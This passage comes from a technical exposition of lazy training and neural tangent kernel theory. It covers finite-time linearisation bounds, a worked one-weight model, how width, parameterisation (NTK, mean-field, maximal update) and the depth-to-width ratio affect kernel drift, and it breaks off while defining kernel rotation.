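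The older proof also multiplies the kernel's change by the full starting error. But a given change in the Jacobian has the largest effect on patterns with large eigenvalues, and the errors on those patterns vanish first. Boix-Adserà and Littwin therefore compare the decay of the errors directly. In a simplified version, the kernel has its final value throughout the run. A pattern for which the Jacobian has singular value s contributes a term of size s·e^(−s²t), which is never more than 1/(2√t) because the first factor is small when s is small and the error has already decayed when s is large. So changing the Jacobian by B changes the decay by at most 2‖B‖√t. Since ‖B‖ is at most Lip(Dh)√(TR₀)/α, the gap after time T is at most 2κ_T‖r₀‖. The full proof lets the kernel move by cutting the run into short intervals in which it is nearly constant, and gets a bound of (2κ_T + 3κ_T²)‖r₀‖. The 6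 in the theorem comes from simplifying this bound.

Written as a fraction of the starting error, the theorem becomes a formula that is easy to use:

gap / ‖r₀‖ ≤ 3T Lip(Dh) ‖r₀‖ / α

In the units of the older bound, the right-hand side of the newer one is 3Nκ, so the older bound is tighter when N is below about 3 and the newer one is tighter above that. With N = 100 and κ = 0.001, the older bound gives 10, which is useless, and the newer one gives 0.3. Keeping the gap fixed while training longer requires raising α in proportion to T. Boix-Adserà and Littwin restate the older bound with R₀ in place of ‖r₀‖² = 2R₀, so their version is half as large as it should be.

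They also prove that, for any choice of α, T, Lip(Dh) and R₀, some model with a single weight has a gap of at least min(κ_T √R₀, √R₀)/5. Any bound that uses only these four quantities can therefore improve on theirs by at most a constant factor. A particular head may still stay far closer to its linearisation than the worst model with the same four values.

Another theorem by Chizat and colleagues has no limit on training time. If the smallest eigenvalue σ² of the starting kernel table is positive and h(w₀) = 0, the gap stays of order 1/α throughout training. For squared loss, this needs α to exceed 32‖y*‖ ‖Dh‖ Lip(Dh)/σ³, which becomes very large when σ is close to zero. They also show that the weights of the two models stay close enough for their predictions on new inputs to differ only by order (log α)/α.

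### A model with one weight

The model behind the converse is simple enough to solve by hand. It is

h(w) = aw + ½bw²

with w starting at 0. Its slope is a + bw, so a is the gradient feature at the start and b is the curvature. Set T = 100, a = 1/√T = 0.1, b = 1 and R₀ = 0.5, which makes the target y* = √(2R₀) = 1. The linearised model has the constant kernel a² = 0.01, so its error after time 100 is e^(−1) = 0.368 for every α.

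In the real model the kernel is the squared slope, which equals a² + 2(1 − r)/α when the error is r. It grows as the error shrinks, and the error obeys

dr/dt = −(a² + 2(1 − r)/α) r

This is a logistic equation. With A = a² + 2/α, its solution is

r(t) = A / (2/α + a² e^(At))

For α = 1,000, A = 0.012 and r(100) = 0.012/(0.002 + 0.0332) = 0.341. The gap to the linearised model is 0.368 − 0.341 = 0.027. The bounds come from κ_T = (100/1,000) × 0.707 = 0.071, which gives 0.010 from below and 0.30 from above. Repeating this for other scales gives:

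| Output scale α | Criterion κ | Lower bound | Actual gap | Upper bound | Final slope (0.1 at start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 2 (ceiling) | 0.458 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2 (ceiling) | 0.165 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.30 | 0.106 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0027 | 0.030 | 0.1006 |

At α = 10, the slope more than quadruples and the kernel rises from 0.01 to 0.21. By time 100, the real model has fitted its target almost perfectly, while the linearised one still has 37% of its initial error. The upper bound of 2 holds trivially here because both errors lie between 0 and 1.

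If training continued, both models would reach the target and the gap would close, but the real model would stop at a weight of 0.36 and the linearised one at 1.0. Agreement on the labelled examples after long training therefore isn't evidence of laziness.

At α = 1,000 the upper bound is about eleven times the actual gap. The unsimplified form (2κ_T + 3κ_T²)‖r₀‖ gives 0.16. The older T² bound gives 0.12, the tightest of the three, because this run is short, with N only about 1.2.

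### Estimates for the 1,024-neuron head

Suppose the 2,000 ratings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the head's starting output is zero. Then ‖r₀‖ = √2,000 ≈ 44.7. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the curvature for one photograph is √(2/m) ≈ 0.044, so for all of them together it is at most √2,000 × 0.044 ≈ 1.98. If the cosines between feature vectors cluster around 0.5, the kernel table has 2 on the diagonal and about 0.942 elsewhere, and its largest eigenvalue is about 1,885. The criterion is then

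κ ≈ 44.7 × 1.98 / 1,885 ≈ 0.047

Training is less lazy than κ suggests, because κ is based on the largest eigenvalue, 1,885, which belongs to a pattern in which all photographs have nearly the same value. That pattern describes the average rating, which is zero here. The eigenvalues add up to 4,000, so the other 1,999 average about 1.06. To fit the differences between photographs, the weights have to move about √(1,885/1.06) ≈ 42 times as far as κ implies, and the Jacobian could change by up to twice its own size over that distance.

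The time-dependent bound is no more reassuring. At a rate of 1.06, the errors fall to 1% at about T = 4.35, and the formula 3T Lip(Dh)‖r₀‖/α then bounds the gap at roughly 1,150/α of the starting error. Guaranteeing a gap below 10% would therefore require an output scale α of more than 11,000.

Both figures are worst cases, and there is good reason to expect less drift. The curvature bound assumes that the weights move in the most damaging direction, in which each neuron's output weight and its input to the ReLU change with matching signs. Under gradient descent from a random start, the change in a neuron's output weight does not depend on that weight's starting sign to leading order, whereas the change in its input weights flips with that sign. Half of the neurons have each sign, so most of the products of the two changes cancel. With symmetrised initialisation, the twins' products cancel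 exactly to leading order. This fits the measurements of Lee and colleagues, in which the kernel drifted by only about 1/m.

Proofs that track every constant are usually this pessimistic. Zhu proved convergence for lazily trained two-layer networks in the proof assistant Lean, which checks each step. For a tanh network and just 16 labelled examples with 8 features each, the theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons. A head that fails such a condition may still be lazy, so these estimates don't settle whether the 1,024-neuron head is lazy.

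### What the theorems leave out

Both finite-time bounds assume that the Jacobian changes gradually, but the Jacobian of a ReLU head jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off for some photograph. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that even shallow ReLU networks have no uniform smoothness constant, so Lip(Dh) has no finite value to insert in the bounds. An estimate that uses 0.044 for the curvature therefore leaves out the error from switching neurons. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) also treats this error as a separate term when linearising a training run.

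The number of switches is often small. A neuron's starting input on a unit-length feature vector follows a standard normal distribution. If training moves each input by at most 1/32, only neurons that start within 1/32 of zero can switch, or about 25 out of 1,024 (2.5%). *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that when only the neurons' biases train, the number of switches per input grows at most like √m. The fraction of neurons that switch therefore shrinks to zero as m grows, and the kernel drifts by order 1/√m. Chizat and colleagues counted switches in their image classifiers and took a share of unchanged activations close to 100% as strong evidence of an effective linearisation.

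The bounds describe gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) proves a version for ordinary gradient descent with squared loss and a smooth Jacobian. If the step size is at most 1/B², where B is an upper bound on ‖Dh‖, the relative gap after N steps of that maximum size is at most 1.5N²κ. This is the older bound of Chizat and colleagues with an extra factor of 1.5. For the head above, whose largest eigenvalue is 1,885, the step size can be at most about 0.0005.

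In the simplified models of *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), larger steps can make the loss rise sharply until the network leaves the lazy regime and settles where the loss has lower curvature. Mild gradient noise disrupts the linearisation less. For scaled models αh trained with added gradient noise, *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) finds that the probability of the weights differing from the linearised weights by more than ε is of order 1/(εα), as long as both runs remain in the lazy regime.

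The step that drops a term from the difference of the two error equations works only for squared loss. For general losses, Chizat and colleagues need either α to be exponential in T or the problem to be well-conditioned, and Boix-Adserà and Littwin leave open whether α polynomial in T is enough. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is harder because the network's weights keep growing during training. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) proves that the lazy regime eventually fails under cross-entropy, but *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) shows that a penalty on the weights can keep a wide network close to its linearisation at all times.

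## Choosing width and parameterisation

The estimates for the 1,024-neuron head were too pessimistic to settle whether it is lazy. Adding neurons does not guarantee that a head becomes lazy. The theorems showing that the kernel stays constant at infinite width assume a particular multiplier in front of the output, which is √(2/m) for the head in the running example. With a different multiplier, or different step sizes, a head can stay outside the lazy regime at any width.

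### The multiplier in front of the output

Write the head as f(z) = α(m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · z), where the starting weights have a fixed typical size and α(m) is any function of the width m. For large m, Chizat and colleagues estimate the laziness criterion κ from the previous section as

κ ≲ 1/√m + 1/(m α(m))

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The estimate follows from how three quantities grow with m:

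- The starting output is a sum of m independent terms with mean zero. They partly cancel, so its size is about α(m)√m.
- The squared size of the Jacobian is a sum of m contributions that don't cancel, so it is about m α(m)².
- Each neuron's second derivatives involve only its own weights. The curvature of the whole head is therefore no larger than that of its most curved neuron, which is at most a constant times α(m).

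Substituting these into κ gives

κ ≲ (α(m)√m + ‖y*‖) · α(m) / (m α(m)²) = 1/√m + ‖y*‖/(m α(m))

With α(m) = 1/√m, both terms of the bound equal 1/√m up to constants, so quadrupling the width halves κ. With α(m) = 1/m, the product m α(m) is 1 at every width and the bound never falls below a constant. Any multiplier that shrinks more slowly than 1/m leads to laziness at large enough width, but that width can be very large. For α(m) = m^(−0.9), widening the head from 256 to 4,096 neurons raises m α(m) by only 32%.

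In their lecture notes, Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that a perfect fit exists close to the linearised solution if the Jacobian changes slowly enough compared with its smallest singular value. For this head, the rate of change is proportional to α(m) and the square of the smallest singular value to m α(m)², so the condition again requires m α(m) to exceed some constant. The constant is larger when two photographs have nearly the same gradient features, but κ does not reflect this because it uses the largest singular value.

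Both results give sufficient conditions for lazy training, so they don't prove that a head with multiplier 1/m leaves the lazy regime. A separate theory, the mean-field limit, covers that case. As m grows, a differential equation describes how the distribution of the neurons' weights changes during training, and individual neurons keep moving however large m is.

Chizat and colleagues compared the two multipliers by training "student" networks of increasing width on points from the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, labelled by a "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons. Wide students generalised poorly with multiplier 1/√m, while with 1/m the test loss stayed relatively close to zero. The task favours moving neurons because the labels depend on only three directions in the input. The students also started from ordinary random weights, so those with multiplier 1/√m had a random offset of order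 1. This offset probably accounts for some of their error but is unlikely to account for all of it, because the 50-neuron network in the same paper, which started at zero output, also generalised worse as it became lazy.

### Why curvature shrinks with width

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain the effect of width through the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Their simplest example has one input number x, multiplier 1/√m, a smooth activation and fixed output weights vⱼ = ±1. Changing one neuron's weight doesn't affect the slope with respect to another's, so the Hessian is zero off the diagonal. Its diagonal entries are

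vⱼ σ″(wⱼx) x² / √m

The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry, so the Hessian norm shrinks like 1/√m. The squared length of the gradient is (1/m) Σⱼ x² σ′(wⱼx)², an average over neurons that does not shrink. More generally, the largest influence of any single neuron on the output controls the Hessian and shrinks as the layer widens, while the combined influence of all neurons controls the gradient and does not shrink.

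In a lazy network of width m, each weight moves by only about 1/√m during training, but there are so many weights that their Euclidean distance from the start stays of order 1. It can't be much smaller, because the output has to change by a fixed amount and the gradient has a fixed length. Laziness is often explained by saying that the weights barely move, but this is true only of individual weights. Liu and colleagues conclude that a wide network is nearly linear throughout a ball of fixed radius around its starting weights.

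Widening the network reduces κ by reducing the curvature. Unlike raising the output scale, this works even if the network's initial output is as large as the labels.

A small Hessian doesn't guarantee that the linear approximation is accurate, because the weights must move further when the gradient is also small. With multiplier 1/m, where m is the width, the Hessian norm shrinks like 1/m, faster than with multiplier 1/√m. But the gradient length shrinks like 1/√m, so the weights must move a distance of order √m to fit the same labels. The error of the linear approximation is roughly the curvature times the squared distance, (1/m) × m = 1, so widening the network doesn't reduce it.

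### Narrow layers and nonlinear outputs

Liu and colleagues prove that, for deeper networks of fixed depth with smooth activations, the Hessian norm shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks under the NTK multipliers and requires a linear output layer.

For a head with hidden widths 1,024, 16 and 1,024, the theorem's rate is 1/√16 = 0.25. It would be 1/√1,024 ≈ 0.03 if all the layers had 1,024 neurons. Widening the outer layers does not improve the rate, because each of the 16 middle neurons feeds every neuron above it and has a large influence on the output. With a single middle neuron and quadratic activations in the wide layers, the Hessian norm provably stays above a positive constant even as the other layers become infinitely wide. The middle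 neuron in this example is linear, so a linear projection to a few dimensions also counts as a bottleneck.

They also measured the effect in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 60 one-dimensional points from three classes. The outer two layers had 10,000 neurons each, and the middle one had between 3 and 1,000. The relative change of the tangent kernel fell roughly like one over the square root of the middle width. However, their formula for these networks has no multiplier to compensate for the width of the middle layer, so widening it also enlarges the output, which may account for part of the decline.

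A head with a bottleneck can still be made lazy by subtracting its starting output and raising α, since the scaling argument applies to any smooth model. Another way is to freeze all the weights up to and including those that feed the narrow layer. The narrow layer's 16 outputs are then frozen features, and only the width of the trainable layer above them matters. The 768 features of the running example are also frozen, so they don't count as a hidden layer.

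A nonlinear output also breaks the theorem. Suppose that ratings lie between 0 and 1 and the head ends in a sigmoid s, so that its prediction is s(f). The Hessian of the prediction is

s″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + s′(f) H

where H is the Hessian of f. Widening shrinks H but not ∇f, so the first term survives. Liu and colleagues trained networks with a softmax or swish output at widths from 30 to a million, and the kernel of the final output changed substantially at every width. The kernel of a network with a linear output approached a constant. In the softmax experiment, the two networks were the same network with the same weights, measured before and after the softmax. The remedy is to linearise the score f and treat the sigmoid or softmax as part of the loss.

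### The standard, NTK and maximal update rules

A parameterisation fixes how each layer's multiplier, starting variance and step size change with width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, study all rules in which these are powers of the width. For a head with one hidden layer, the common ones are:

| Rule | Hidden layer: multiplier, starting variance | Output layer: multiplier, starting variance | Step size | Infinite-width limit |
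|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 1 | 1, 1/m | η/m | Fixed kernel |
| NTK | 1, 1 | 1/√m, 1 | η | Fixed kernel |
| Mean-field | 1, 1 | 1/m, 1 | ηm | Feature learning |
| Maximal update (μP) | √m, 1/m | 1/√m, 1/m | η | Feature learning |

Here η doesn't depend on width, and the table omits constants such as √2. For the standard rule, the table uses the largest step size that keeps the output bounded as the width grows. In a deeper head, the layers between the first and the last have multiplier 1 and variance 1/m under the standard and maximal update rules, and multiplier 1/√m and variance 1 under the NTK rule.

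The multiplier alone doesn't determine the regime. As with the running head's √(2/m), moving a factor from a layer's starting weights into its multiplier only changes how fast that layer trains, by the square of the factor. We can therefore move every multiplier into the step sizes, which makes the rules easier to compare:

- The output layer trains with step size η/m under all four rules.
- The hidden layer trains with step size η/m under the standard rule, η under the NTK rule and ηm under the mean-field and maximal update rules.
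- The output weights start at a typical size of 1/√m under the standard and NTK rules, and 1/m under the other two.

The mean-field and maximal update rules are the same for a head with one hidden layer. The maximal update rule extends the mean-field rule to deeper networks.

In one step, a neuron's input changes in proportion to the hidden layer's step size times that neuron's output weight. This product scales as (1/m)(1/√m) = m^(−3/2) under the standard rule, 1/√m under the NTK rule, and m × (1/m) = 1 under the maximal update rule. As the head becomes infinitely wide, the hidden layer keeps moving only under the maximal update rule.

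Yang and Hu consider rules under which the activations and outputs stay bounded and the function changes during training. They prove that, in the infinite-width limit, every such rule either changes the last hidden layer's activations by a non-vanishing amount or makes the network follow gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. Under the rules that allow feature learning, the initial output is always zero, so there is no random offset. The proof covers tanh and a smoothed ReLU, for a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width.

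The theorem implies that a network pretrained in the fixed-kernel limit would end up with essentially its random starting features, so a head trained on them would gain nothing from the pretraining. Real extractors are useful, which is good evidence that they are far from this limit, whatever parameterisation their developers used. This evidence doesn't apply to a new head.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) show in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* that a feature-learning network trained to convergence with weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) also makes the predictions of a kernel method, but its kernel depends on the training labels. They use the multiplier 1/(γ₀m), where γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning and γ₀ → 0 gives the lazy limit. In their test with 300 images and 5,000 neurons, their formula for these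 predictions matched the trained network with weight decay and failed without it. If a trained head agrees with kernel regression on its *final* tangent kernel, that is therefore no evidence that the head was lazy, and the comparison has to use the kernel from the start of training.

### Between the two limits

Yang and Hu's dichotomy applies at infinite width, and a real head lies somewhere between its two regimes. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) mapped this region by varying the width and the output scale α together. They trained α(f − f₀), where f uses the NTK parameterisation and f₀ is its output at initialisation, and divided the loss by α². They varied α over eleven orders of magnitude. Most of their networks had three hidden layers and learned to sort 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images into two classes.

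After rescaling, the test errors and kernel changes for different widths each fell on a single curve when plotted against √m α. This is the same quantity as m α(m) when the multiplier α(m) is α/√m, and it is the inverse of Lauditi and colleagues' γ₀. The boundary between the regimes lies where √m α is of order 1. From about √m α = 1,000 upwards, the test error matched that of a kernel frozen at the start of training.

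They explain this by comparing two times. The neurons' inputs and the output weights change at a rate of about 1/(√m α), so they change substantially only after a time t₁ of order √m α. Until then the training dynamics are linear. A lazy network fits its labels in a time of order 1, so if √m α is much larger than 1, training finishes long before t₁ and the kernel changes only by about 1/(√m α).

If √m α is much smaller than 1, the network reaches t₁ before it has fitted the labels. By then the neurons' contributions have lined up and the unscaled output f has grown by a factor of √m, but the scaled output αf is still only about √m α, which is too small to fit the labels. The weights have to keep growing, and the kernel grows with them. In the experiments, the relative change of the kernel was about (√m α)^(−1.3) in this regime. A rough argument in which all layers grow equally gives an exponent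 of −1.5 for three hidden layers.

With α = 1, the 1,024-neuron head has √m α = 32, which is on the lazy side of the boundary but well short of 1,000. Reaching 1,000 would take a million neurons at α = 1, or an output scale α of about 31 at the present width. These thresholds come from deeper networks trained on images, so they are only rough guides for a head.

Geiger and colleagues also found that lazy training is not always worse. Their fully connected networks usually had lower test error in the lazy regime on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST, EMNIST and CIFAR-10. Feature learning worked better for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and, by a small margin, for a fully connected network on MNIST images reduced to ten dimensions. None of these results transfers directly to an MLP head, which is fully connected but takes pretrained features as input instead of pixels.

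### Widening a head from 256 to 4,096 neurons

According to Yang and Hu, PyTorch's default initialisation follows the standard rule. It draws each layer's weights with a variance proportional to one over the number of inputs to that layer and uses no width-dependent multiplier. Users set the step size themselves and will often leave it unchanged when widening a head, whereas the standard rule in the table shrinks it like 1/m. TensorFlow's default, Glorot initialisation, uses a variance proportional to one over the number of inputs plus outputs. For a hidden layer on 768 features, widening the head from 256 to 4,096 neurons raises that sum from 1,024 to 4,864, so the neurons' starting inputs shrink by a factor of 2.2.

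The table below shows the effect of the sixteenfold widening under each rule. All heads start with the same typical output at 256 neurons, and the last column assumes the standard rule's variances.

| | NTK rule | Mean-field or maximal update | Standard, step size divided by 16 | Standard, step size unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical starting output | Unchanged | Falls 4-fold | Unchanged | Unchanged |
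| Training speed of the output layer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | 16 times faster, or unstable |
| Change in a neuron's input during training | Falls 4-fold | Unchanged | Falls 64-fold | Falls 64-fold if stable |
| Hidden layer's share of the kernel diagonal | Stays at 50% | Stays at 50% | Falls from 0.8% to 0.05% | Falls from 0.8% to 0.05% |

Under the NTK rule, the head becomes lazier. The product √m α rises from 16 to 64, and the rough estimate of κ for 2,000 photographs falls from 0.094 to 0.023. The kernel's drift should fall at least 4-fold based on the 1/√m trend of Geiger and colleagues, or about 16-fold based on the 1/m trend that Lee and colleagues measured.

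Under the maximal update rule, the wider head stays in the same regime as the narrow one. If the 256-neuron head learns features, the 4,096-neuron head does too, so this kind of widening should not make linear theory accurate. Widening mostly reduces noise. The starting output shrinks, and heads that differ only in random seed agree more closely.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compares the NTK and maximal update rules using convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that matched exactly under the two rules at width 128. Under the NTK rule, wider networks trained more slowly and did worse. Under the maximal update rule, they trained slightly faster, and their loss and kernels converged at smaller widths than under the NTK rule.

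Under the standard rule, the hidden layer contributes less than 1% of the kernel even at 256 neurons, and widening the network reduces this share further. The head's kernel is then close to κ₁, so it differs from the full kernel K(u) even without feature learning.

The wider head may not train at all if the step size stays the same. With 2,000 photographs whose features have cosines near 0.5, and half the sum of squared errors as the loss, the largest eigenvalue of the starting kernel table is about 157,000 at 256 neurons and 2.5 million at 4,096. Gradient descent on the linearised head is stable only for steps below 2 divided by that eigenvalue, so the limit falls from about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁷. Yang and Hu also found that the largest usable step size shrank like 1/m under the standard rule, in ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, but it stayed constant under the maximal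 update rule.

Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, doesn't avoid the problem. In the first steps it moves every weight by roughly the step size, however small the gradient. If all 4,096 output weights move in a helpful direction, the output changes 16 times as much as with 256. When Vyas and colleagues trained transformers under the standard rule with Adam and a fixed step size, the loss of the widest ones stayed flat. Dividing Adam's step size by 16 for the whole head restores the size of the output change, but it also makes the neurons' inputs move 16 times less per step, which pushes the head towards the lazy regime. The hidden layer keeps learning at the same rate if the step size is reduced only for the output layer and the output weights start at a size proportional to 1/m.

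## Depth and the ratio of depth to width

The parameterisation rules compare heads of different widths at the same depth. The infinite-width theorems of Jacot and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues also fix the number of layers, so depth becomes negligible relative to width as width grows. These theorems do not establish whether 64 neurons per layer is wide enough for an eight-layer head.

In a network with L hidden layers of n neurons each, every layer adds a random fluctuation of relative size about 1/√n to the signal. If the fluctuations are independent across layers, together they add up to about √(L/n). The accuracy of the infinite-width description therefore depends on the depth-to-width ratio L/n. Some authors define depth as the number of weight layers, which is one more than the number of hidden layers. The ratio of 0.002 given earlier for the running head uses that definition,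 and counting hidden layers instead halves it to 0.001.

### A product of random gains

Consider a ReLU layer without constant terms, and draw its weights with mean 0 and variance 2/n. If the incoming vector has length ‖x‖, each neuron's input is normal with variance 2‖x‖²/n. The layer's gain G, meaning the squared length of its output divided by the squared length of its input, is then

G = (1/n) Σᵢ 2σ(gᵢ)²,  i = 1, …, n

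where the gᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. Half of the time σ(g)² equals g², and otherwise it is zero. The average of 2σ(g)² is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, and the average of its square is 4 × ½ × 3 = 6, because g⁴ has mean 3. Each term has variance 6 − 1 = 5, so G has mean 1 and variance 5/n.

The distribution of G doesn't depend on the direction of the incoming vector, so the gains of different layers are independent. After L layers, the squared length of the signal has changed by the factor P = G₁G₂⋯G_L, with

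E[P] = 1 and Var(P) = (1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1 ≈ e^(5L/n) − 1

The variance grows exponentially because gains multiply. The average of P stays at 1, but its logarithm is a sum of L random terms with a slightly negative mean, so the median of P falls to about e^(−2.5L/n). A deep, narrow head therefore shrinks the signal for most random seeds and enlarges it a lot for a few. Part of the variance comes from neurons that switch off. In a linear network, where none do, each gain has variance 2/n if the weights have variance 1/n.

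This spread carries over to the tangent kernel. For one photograph, a weight layer's contribution to the kernel is the squared length of the signal entering that layer times the squared length of the gradient arriving from above. The gradient passes backwards through its own random gains, which also have mean 1 and variance 5/n. Each layer's contribution is thus a product of L gains, with forward gains from below the layer and backward gains from above it.

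### How far the kernel varies between random seeds

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel of a fully connected ReLU network at the start of training satisfies

E[K(x,x)²] / E[K(x,x)]² ≃ e^(5L/n)

where ≃ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors that don't depend on depth or width. The ratio on the left, the dispersion, equals 1 if the kernel is the same for every seed. If depth and width grow together, it stays above 1, and the kernel remains random however large the network is.

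They reach the exponent by counting paths. A ReLU network's output is a sum over all paths from an input feature to the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Squaring the kernel produces groups of four paths. Because the weights have mean zero, a group has a nonzero average only if its paths cross every connection an even number of times, which in effect leaves two random paths. In any layer, these two meet at the same neuron with probability 1/n, and a meeting multiplies the group's contribution by 6. A factor of 3 comes from the three ways four paths can pair up on leaving a neuron, and a factor of 2 comes from the fact that one neuron is on half of the time, while two separate neurons are both on a quarter of the time. The average factor per layer is (1 − 1/n) + 6/n = 1 + 5/n, the same as in the calculation with gains.

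If the layers have different widths, Hanin and Nica replace L/n with the sum of 1/nⱼ over the layers. For the head with hidden widths 1,024, 16 and 1,024 from the discussion of bottlenecks, the sum is 0.064. The 16-neuron layer alone contributes 0.0625, as much as 64 layers of 1,024 neurons.

For particular heads, one needs the constants as well as the exponent. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, calculated them. When two different layers of weights contribute to the kernel, the hidden layers between them act on one contribution through a forward gain and on the other through a backward gain. These two gains are only weakly correlated, and the average of their product is 1 + 1/n instead of 1 + 5/n. For a head without constant terms and with the √(2/n) multiplier at each layer, the dispersion is then approximately the average, over all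 pairs i, j of weight layers, of

(1 + 5/n)^(L − |i − j|) (1 + 1/n)^|i − j|

With one hidden layer this gives 1 + 3/n, which matches the standard deviation of 0.11 around a mean of 2 found earlier for 1,024 neurons. Other heads compare as follows:

| Hidden layers | Ratio L/n | e^(5L/n) | Kernel dispersion | Standard deviation of K(x,x), relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,024 neurons | 0.001 | 1.005 | 1.003 | 5% |
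| 2 of 1,024 neurons | 0.002 | 1.010 | 1.006 | 8% |
| 8 of 1,024 neurons | 0.008 | 1.040 | 1.028 | 17% |
| 8 of 64 neurons | 0.125 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 74% |

With two layers of 1,024 neurons, the infinite-width formula approximates the kernel fairly well. With eight layers of 64 neurons, the same kernel entry typically differs by a factor of nearly two between two random seeds, so one has to compute the kernel from the actual starting weights.

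*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* builds its account of finite networks on this ratio. It starts from the infinitely wide network and adds corrections in powers of L/n, the first of which makes the linear model slightly nonlinear. For large networks, the formula of Seleznova and Kutyniok shows how such an expansion behaves. Expanded in L/n, the excess of the dispersion over 1 begins

(11/3)(L/n) + (43/6)(L/n)² + …

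At L/n = 0.125, the two terms are 0.46 and 0.11, and the full formula gives 0.59, so these two corrections are nearly enough. At L/n = 1, the two terms add up to about 11, but the full formula gives 55, so the expansion is too inaccurate to use.

Whether training is lazy depends on how much the kernel changes during training, so a large spread in the initial kernel between seeds doesn't by itself rule it out. A network can start with an unusual kernel and keep it, and the model linearised around its starting weights would still be accurate. If seeds differ only by a factor that multiplies the whole kernel matrix, the difference affects just the speed of training.

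Hanin and Nica also bounded the kernel's first movement. For squared loss and one gradient step on a single example, the average change in K(x,x), relative to its average value and per unit of step size, is

E[ΔK] / E[K] ≃ (L²/(n n₀)) e^(5L/n)

where n₀ is the number of input features. At a fixed depth it shrinks like 1/n, in line with the drift that Lee and colleagues measured. Depth enters the prefactor squared, because the gradient of each layer depends on the weights of all the others. At the same step size, eight layers of 64 neurons give a first change a few hundred times as large as two layers of 1,024. The estimate is rough because of the unknown constants. Hanin and Nica say it is unclear whether the same holds for batches with several examples.

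### Ordered, critical and chaotic starting weights

The variance 2/n kept the average gain of a ReLU layer at 1. Seleznova and Kutyniok allow any variance σ_w²/n, which makes the average gain a = σ_w²/2. There are three phases:

- In the ordered phase, a < 1, signals and gradients shrink from layer to layer.
- In the chaotic phase, a > 1, they grow.
- The critical case a = 1 lies on the boundary, which researchers call the edge of chaos.

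They studied fully connected ReLU networks whose constant terms start at zero but are trained, and they let depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio. The phases affect the kernel as follows:

| Phase | Spread of the kernel between seeds | Relative change of K(x,x) in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Critical | Grows exponentially with L/n | Grows exponentially with L/n (Hanin and Nica) |
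| Chaotic | Grows exponentially with L/n, and faster | Grows without limit at a constant step size |

In the ordered phase, the biases keep the kernel stable. Each layer's biases contribute an amount proportional to a raised to the number of layers above it. If a < 1, these contributions form a geometric series, and the weights' share of the kernel shrinks like aᴸ. The kernel therefore comes mostly from the last few layers, which are too few for the random gains to accumulate.

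This stability comes with slow training. In the experiments of Seleznova and Kutyniok, the kernel value for two different inputs quickly approaches the value for two identical inputs as an ordered network gets deeper. Such a kernel hardly distinguishes one input from another, so fitting the differences between their labels takes very long.

The head in the running example has no constant terms, so it can't benefit from the ordered phase in this way. In Seleznova and Kutyniok's formulas, the weights' part of the kernel has a mean proportional to a^(L−1) and a mean square proportional to a^(2(L−1)). The factors of a cancel in the ratio of the mean square to the squared mean, so smaller starting weights don't change the relative spread.

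PyTorch's default initialisation for a linear layer corresponds to σ_w² = 1/3, so a = 1/6. A stack of eight such layers with ReLUs between them is deep in the ordered phase, and each layer divides the squared length of the signal by about six. Starting at criticality requires setting σ_w² = 2 explicitly, which is the usual He initialisation.

Scaling the output does little to counter the effects of depth in the chaotic phase. Multiplying the output by a constant α leaves the dispersion unchanged, because it multiplies the mean square and the squared mean by the same factor. Seleznova and Kutyniok also find that a deep chaotic network becomes lazy only if α grows exponentially with depth.

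Their theorem covers only the first training step on a single example, so it does not show that an ordered network follows linear theory throughout training. When they trained networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the kernel changed appreciably even in the ordered phase. It moved towards a block structure, with larger values for pairs of images from the same class.

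### Kernel rotation during training

In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) measured the kernel's spread at initialization and its movement during training in the same networks. They used MLPs and convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over an image. The width of a CNN is its number of channels C, the number of filters per layer.

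For the starting spread they used the excess dispersion, D₀ = E[K₀(x,x)²]/E[K₀(x,x)]² − 1. To measure movement they computed the kernel table on 256 fixed training images before training, K₀, and after it, K_T. Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries of two tables, and ‖A‖ for √⟨A, A⟩. The kernel rotation and the relative kernel change are

R = 1 − ⟨K_T, K₀⟩ / (‖K_T‖ ‖K₀‖)
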